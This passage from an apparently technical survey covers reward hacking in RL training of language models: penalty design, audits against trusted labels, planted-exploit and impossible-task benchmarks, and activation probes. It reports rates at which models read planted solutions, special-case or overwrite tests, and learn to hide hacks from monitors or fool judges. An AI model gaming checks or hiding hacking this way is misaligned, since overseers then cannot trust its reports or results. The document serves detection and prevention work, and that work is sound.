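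Once a review confirms a hack, the designer must decide what reward it gets. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) leaves such rollouts out of training, so they have no direct effect on the policy. Beam and MiMo-V2.6 set the reward to 0. Suppose a group of eight has two honest successes, one hack that passes and five failures. If the hack's reward is left unchanged, GRPO gives it the same advantage as the honest successes, +1.29. If its reward is set to 0 before the group statistics are calculated, it gets −0.58 and the honest successes get +1.73.

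A partial penalty is riskier. If the hack keeps a reward of 0.25 in the same group, its advantage is −0.07 and an honest failure's is −0.67, so training still favours hacking over failing honestly. If the other seven rollouts all fail, the hack's advantage is +2.65 whether its reward is 0.25 or 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In *Countdown-Code*, partial penalties kept cheating below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The partial penalties may have worked because many groups also contained honest successes. Detection was also unusually easy there, since cheating always meant changing a protected part of the files.

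In MiMo-V2.6's final training run, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout. The model that reviews the rollouts also ranks passing patches by quality and gives the better ones more of the positive advantage. Audits found that without this ranking, policies increasingly suppressed error messages and loosened input checks to get patches through the tests. These habits don't amount to tampering, but a plain pass-or-fail label still rewards them.

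Penalties work best as a backup to removing the opportunity to hack, because penalising what a monitor flags can teach a policy to hide its hacking instead of stopping. Wong and colleagues found this even with highly accurate monitors.

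## Checking during and after training that the reward tracks the goal

A policy that has stopped hacking and one that has learned to hide its hacking can have the same reward curve. Telling them apart takes trusted labels on fresh rollouts throughout training, in addition to the audit beforehand. At each checkpoint, the designer should:

1. Draw a random sample of rollouts marked 1 and another of rollouts marked 0, with at most one per task and the same mix of tasks each time.
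2. Remove the checker's labels and mix in some rollouts from earlier checkpoints, so that a gradual change in the reviewers' standards doesn't look like a change in the policy.
3. Apply the trusted label.
4. Estimate true success and plot it, with its margin of error, beside the reward.

The estimate combines both samples:

true success = reward × precision + (1 − reward) × share of true successes among rollouts marked 0

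Checkpoints have to be close together because exploits can spread quickly. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that planted eight biases in model judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Auditing every 50 steps would have caught even the fastest exploit early, but with an audit every 500 steps, all six would have begun before the first audit.

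### A worked example

Suppose the reward rises from 60% to 75% between two checkpoints while precision falls from 95% to 70%.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Marked 1 | 60% | 75% |
| Precision | 95% | 70% |
| Rewarded true successes | 57% | 52.5% |
| Rewarded failures | 3% | 22.5% |

The reward has gone up by 15 points, but rewarded true successes have gone down by 4.5. Whether the designer can be sure of that fall depends on the size of the audit. With 100 audited successes per checkpoint, the standard error of the change is:

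√(0.60² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.75² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 3.7 points

The 95% interval therefore runs from a fall of 11.7 points to a rise of 2.7, so the fall is within sampling error. With 400 audited successes per checkpoint, the standard error halves and the interval runs from a fall of 8.1 points to a fall of 0.9. (This treats the reward itself as exact, which is reasonable if it averages thousands of rollouts.)

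The drop in precision is much easier to detect. Even with only 100 audited successes, the interval for the drop runs from 15 to 35 points, so a small audit is enough to justify pausing the run, though not to show that the agent has become worse.

The table leaves out true successes that the checker marked 0. If there were none at the earlier checkpoint but they made up 18% of the 0s at the later one, they would add 0.25 × 18% = 4.5 percentage points and cancel the fall in true success. It is also plausible that the fall is larger than the table shows. If 10% of the earlier 0s were correct answers in an unexpected format, and the policy has since learned the expected format, true success has fallen from 61% to 52.5%. Part of the rise in reward would then come from the checker passing the kind of correct answer it used to fail.

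Auditing the rollouts marked 0 matters most on hard tasks. If the checker marks only 5% of rollouts as 1, finding one true success among 100 audited 0s raises the estimated success rate from about 5% to about 6%.

Precision does fall in practice. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. In Huang and colleagues' run with a fine-tuned judge, the reward began to diverge from the trusted labels at around step 450.

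Entropy, a measure shown on many training dashboards of how varied the policy's choices are, is a poor substitute for trusted labels. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, saw accuracy improve in some runs where entropy rose and in others where it fell.

### Instruments for catching hacks

Careful reviewers can read only a few hundred rollouts, so designers also need instruments that run automatically. Each has a different blind spot.

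| Instrument | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Wrong behaviour on further inputs | Copied fixes, poor code, anything still untested |
| Planted exploits | Use of the planted shortcut | Every other shortcut |
| Impossible tasks | Special-casing when no honest pass exists | Behaviour when an honest pass is possible |
| Model review of transcripts | Suspicious commands and edits | Hacks that resemble ordinary code |
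| Internal activations | Patterns associated with a known hack | Unfamiliar hacks |

Hidden tests are the easiest check to run on every rollout, but they can also be wrong, as Zhang's extra tests sometimes were. So a widening gap between the reward and the hidden-test score is more informative than the size of the gap at any one time.

#### Planted exploits

A designer can also plant a shortcut and record whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated file system to a collection of text games. In some games the file system contained a hidden file with the solution, and in others it contained source code with a bug the player could exploit. Two-player games exposed the opponent's instructions. Software flagged each use of a shortcut, so no judge had to interpret the transcript.

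The table shows how often four of the twelve models used three of these shortcuts at least once in a session of three games.

| Model | Read the solution | Exploited the bug | Read the opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% |

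A low rate on one shortcut doesn't predict a low rate on another, so a designer should plant several kinds of shortcut. The figures for the bug come from about 25 sessions per model, so small differences in the table mean little.

Most models hacked more as the games got harder. Prompts that forbade hacking reduced it but didn't eliminate it. When models kept their memory across ten games of Wordle, those that hacked once almost always hacked again.

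Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder named "admin" that the agent could open, and logged every access. They tested five models with five versions of the prompt, for a total of 2,225 rollouts, at a cost of about $2,500.

GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files on 34.5% of tasks when the prompt had no warning. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions lowered this to 15.9%, and telling the model not to access solutions or tests lowered it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the general warning (59.8%) than without a warning (47.7%). It still opened the folder on 16.3% of tasks when the prompt named the folder and forbade reading it. The general warning is the most realistic condition, because a designer who knew the exact loophole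 would normally close it.

These rates are a lower bound on hacking because an agent that cheats in some other way counts as honest. They may also include behaviour that some designers would accept. The note inside the folder describes the files but doesn't forbid reading them. In one rollout without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them.

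A designer who uses planted exploits during training should keep the rollouts that contain them out of the updates. Otherwise, training would either reinforce the planted shortcut or teach the policy to avoid that specific shortcut.

#### Tasks that only cheating can pass

ImpossibleBench gives a coding agent tests that contradict the written specification. An agent that follows the specification fails the tests, so every pass is a violation and nobody has to judge the code. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on it, and each hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another hacking benchmark, the same models hacked at most 2%.

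Of the four models, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the tasks with planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. The benchmarks therefore measure different habits, and neither measures general honesty. ImpossibleBench also doesn't show why a model special-cases a test. The model may do so to get a pass, or because it takes the tests to be more authoritative than the specification. For monitoring, the change in the hacking rate from one checkpoint to the next is more useful than the rate itself, but a rate that starts near 100% has little room to rise.

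#### Reading transcripts and activations

Model reviewers work better on a whole training run than on a single patch. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an auditing agent flagged all six hacked training runs without access to the judge that supplied the reward. Rajan cites a test on SWE-bench Verified in which a model recognised malicious patches with only 55.4% accuracy. A run contains thousands of rollouts, so a reviewer can notice a hack that recurs, but it may still miss one that appears only once.

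Readings of internal activations don't depend on what the model writes. Wu and Tang, whose models learned to overwrite their tests, used pairs of contrasting sentences to find a direction in the activations for taking shortcuts. According to Gupta and Joshi, readings along this direction tracked hacking as it developed during training. When the researchers used the readings to reduce the advantages of suspicious rollouts, Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Suppressing the direction only while the trained model generated answers lowered the rate to 72.3%.

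This evidence covers one exploit in two small models, and the method requires access to the model's internals. A designer who trains on the readings also needs another way to confirm that hacking has fallen.

### When the trusted label is fooled

A trusted label can fail in the same way as the reward, especially if both come from language models. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against judges that reason before scoring. The policies learned to write text that also fooled a stronger "gold" judge, which the researchers had kept out of training to use as the standard. One policy reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark with such text. A plot of reward against the gold judge's score would have shown the two rising together.

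Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because they make similar mistakes. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent ones. Rajan had a third model review 40 of the SWE-smith patches whose results differed from the known fix's. It agreed with the first reviewer on 90% and with the second on 88%. All three models came from the same developer, so they could share a blind spot that their agreement would not reveal.

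A reliable judge can also apply the wrong standard. In the medical study, a stronger judge did not become less accurate during training, but judges that compared answers without the list of criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

The best protection is to use several kinds of trusted label whose errors have different causes, such as running the code, a model's review and an expert's reading. The designer should set at least one of them aside and not use it for any decision during the run. Choosing the checkpoint with the best trusted score mildly optimises for that score, so the score will tend to overstate how good the checkpoint is.

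### Judging the finished agent

The final test should use tasks that the policy hasn't trained on, preferably ones published after the model's training data was collected. Even on these tasks, a score can rise because the grader recognizes more of the agent's answers, even if no more of them are correct. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) took models trained with RLVR on mathematics and tested them on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. Graders copied from public code mostly looked for the answer inside a box, a formatting command common in mathematical text. Before RLVR, the models usually stated their answer in a sentence, and training taught them to use the box.

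Across four pairs of models, each compared before and after training, these graders measured an average gain of 22.5 points. A grader that accepted either format measured a gain of 4.0 points on the same outputs, so 82% of the reported improvement came from a change of format. When independent language models read the answers instead, the share was 77%. The share was close to zero for a larger pair with a different training recipe, so it has to be measured each time, which only requires rescoring stored outputs with a second grader.

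Average accuracy can also hold steady or rise while an agent loses the ability to solve some tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority-vote training in which the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it on only 0.7%. Single-attempt accuracy still stayed flat or rose, probably because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve. Evaluators can detect such losses, including those caused by less varied attempts, by checking results for each task and measuring success over many attempts as well as one.

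Finally, a result on one family of models may not hold for another. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and some Qwen models improve even when the reward contains no information.

### The dispute over random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different 0/1 rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

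| An answer earned a 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| It was correct | 29.1 |
| It matched the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip came up heads | 21.4 |
| It contained a box with something in it | 13.8 |

Random rewards seldom helped Llama and OLMo models, and often made them worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data was collected, Qwen gained clearly more from correct labels than from the other rewards, which changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

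The coin flip is the puzzling case because, with a J of 0, the earlier analysis implies that the policy should drift without improving on average. Researchers have proposed three main explanations.

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, presents clipping, which limits how much each update can change a token's probability, as the explanation for the gain from random rewards. The limit is proportional, so with a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96%, while one with 5% can rise only to 6%. Random updates could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code while working out 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the rest. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. The gain did not reappear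 in the paper's main runs without clipping, although repeated runs varied widely.

Chen and colleagues disagree. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and training without it often improved accuracy. They argue that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If c of the G answers in a group are correct, replacing a perfect checker with a coin flip lowers the correct answers' total advantage by c(G − c)/G on average. For a group of 16, the reduction is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

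However, the formula also gives 1.75 when only two answers are correct, so it doesn't favour strong models over very weak ones. It measures a loss relative to correct labels, and a coin flip gives correct answers no advantage on average, so a smaller loss can't by itself explain an improvement.

The third explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before training began. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen reproduced none. When they then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that training with spurious rewards activates memorised shortcuts.

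Wu and colleagues also found that the official chat format lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to what it could do without that format. A fair baseline is therefore the untrained model's score under its best prompt.

Contamination probably explains much of the result on MATH-500, but not every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated word problems and saved versions of OLMo-2, whose development is public. They gave two versions the same stored answers and random rewards, with 16 runs each. One version was saved at the end of general pre-training, and the other shortly after the developers switched to more task-focused data.

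| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference between the two versions must come from what each had already learned. Mao and colleagues conclude that random training can bring out abilities the model has but doesn't yet use reliably. But the results vary widely. With answers from the earlier version, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, while the average gain was 4.5 points. Picking the best run requires the correct answers, so random rewards alone couldn't deliver the 80%.

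The mechanism is still disputed, but the practical advice doesn't depend on it. A designer who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on correct labels might credit them with the full 29.1-point gain, even though random rewards produced a gain of 21.4 points. The 7.7-point difference is a better estimate of what the labels added, but still a rough one, because the two kinds of training may improve the model in different ways. The comparison needs several random-reward runs, since the result of a single run can be far from the average. It also needs problems that the model can't have memorised, and a run that rewards only the format.

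### Test passes and acceptable work

An agent can improve on new tasks for the right reasons and still produce work that its users would reject. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this gap for software in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches that AI models had written for 95 tasks. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

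The maintainers also reviewed some of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was still 24.2 percentage points below their test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points, and maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the patches that passed.

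Some rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Patches that work but ignore conventions are false positives only if the goal is a patch that a maintainer would accept.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from a model as one from a person. METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable. To check this, maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and found one task where the tests had rejected valid work, but with so few tasks, the true rate could be several times higher.

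The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, so the gap doesn't show a limit on what the models could do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. METR had earlier compared tests with its own staff's review on 18 tasks, using a single model. The reference patches for those tasks averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 here, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

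Designers can use a maintainer's decision as a trusted label, but it is noisy. Including known good patches in every batch, as METR did, shows how much of the rejection rate is due to the reviewers rather than the patches.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their checkers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors, and they proposed a list of what to report. The table summarizes their list, and its last row adds what readers need to know about an agent.

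| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Name, version and settings, with the final grader described separately |
| Errors | Both error rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own rollouts at the start and end of training; whether the errors are random or exploitable; the share of unreadable answers |
| Training | Trusted labels beside the reward; the final checkpoint as well as the best; variation between runs |
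| Baselines | Random rewards and format-only rewards |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; benchmarks newer than the model; a test for contamination; results per task and over many attempts |
| Data | Audits of reference answers; filtering of example rollouts by true success; the checker's verdicts and the code |
| Majority-vote training | Accuracy of the labels as well as of the answer keys |
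| Agents | Files, tests and network the agent could reach; hacking rates, with the prompt and the planted exploits used |
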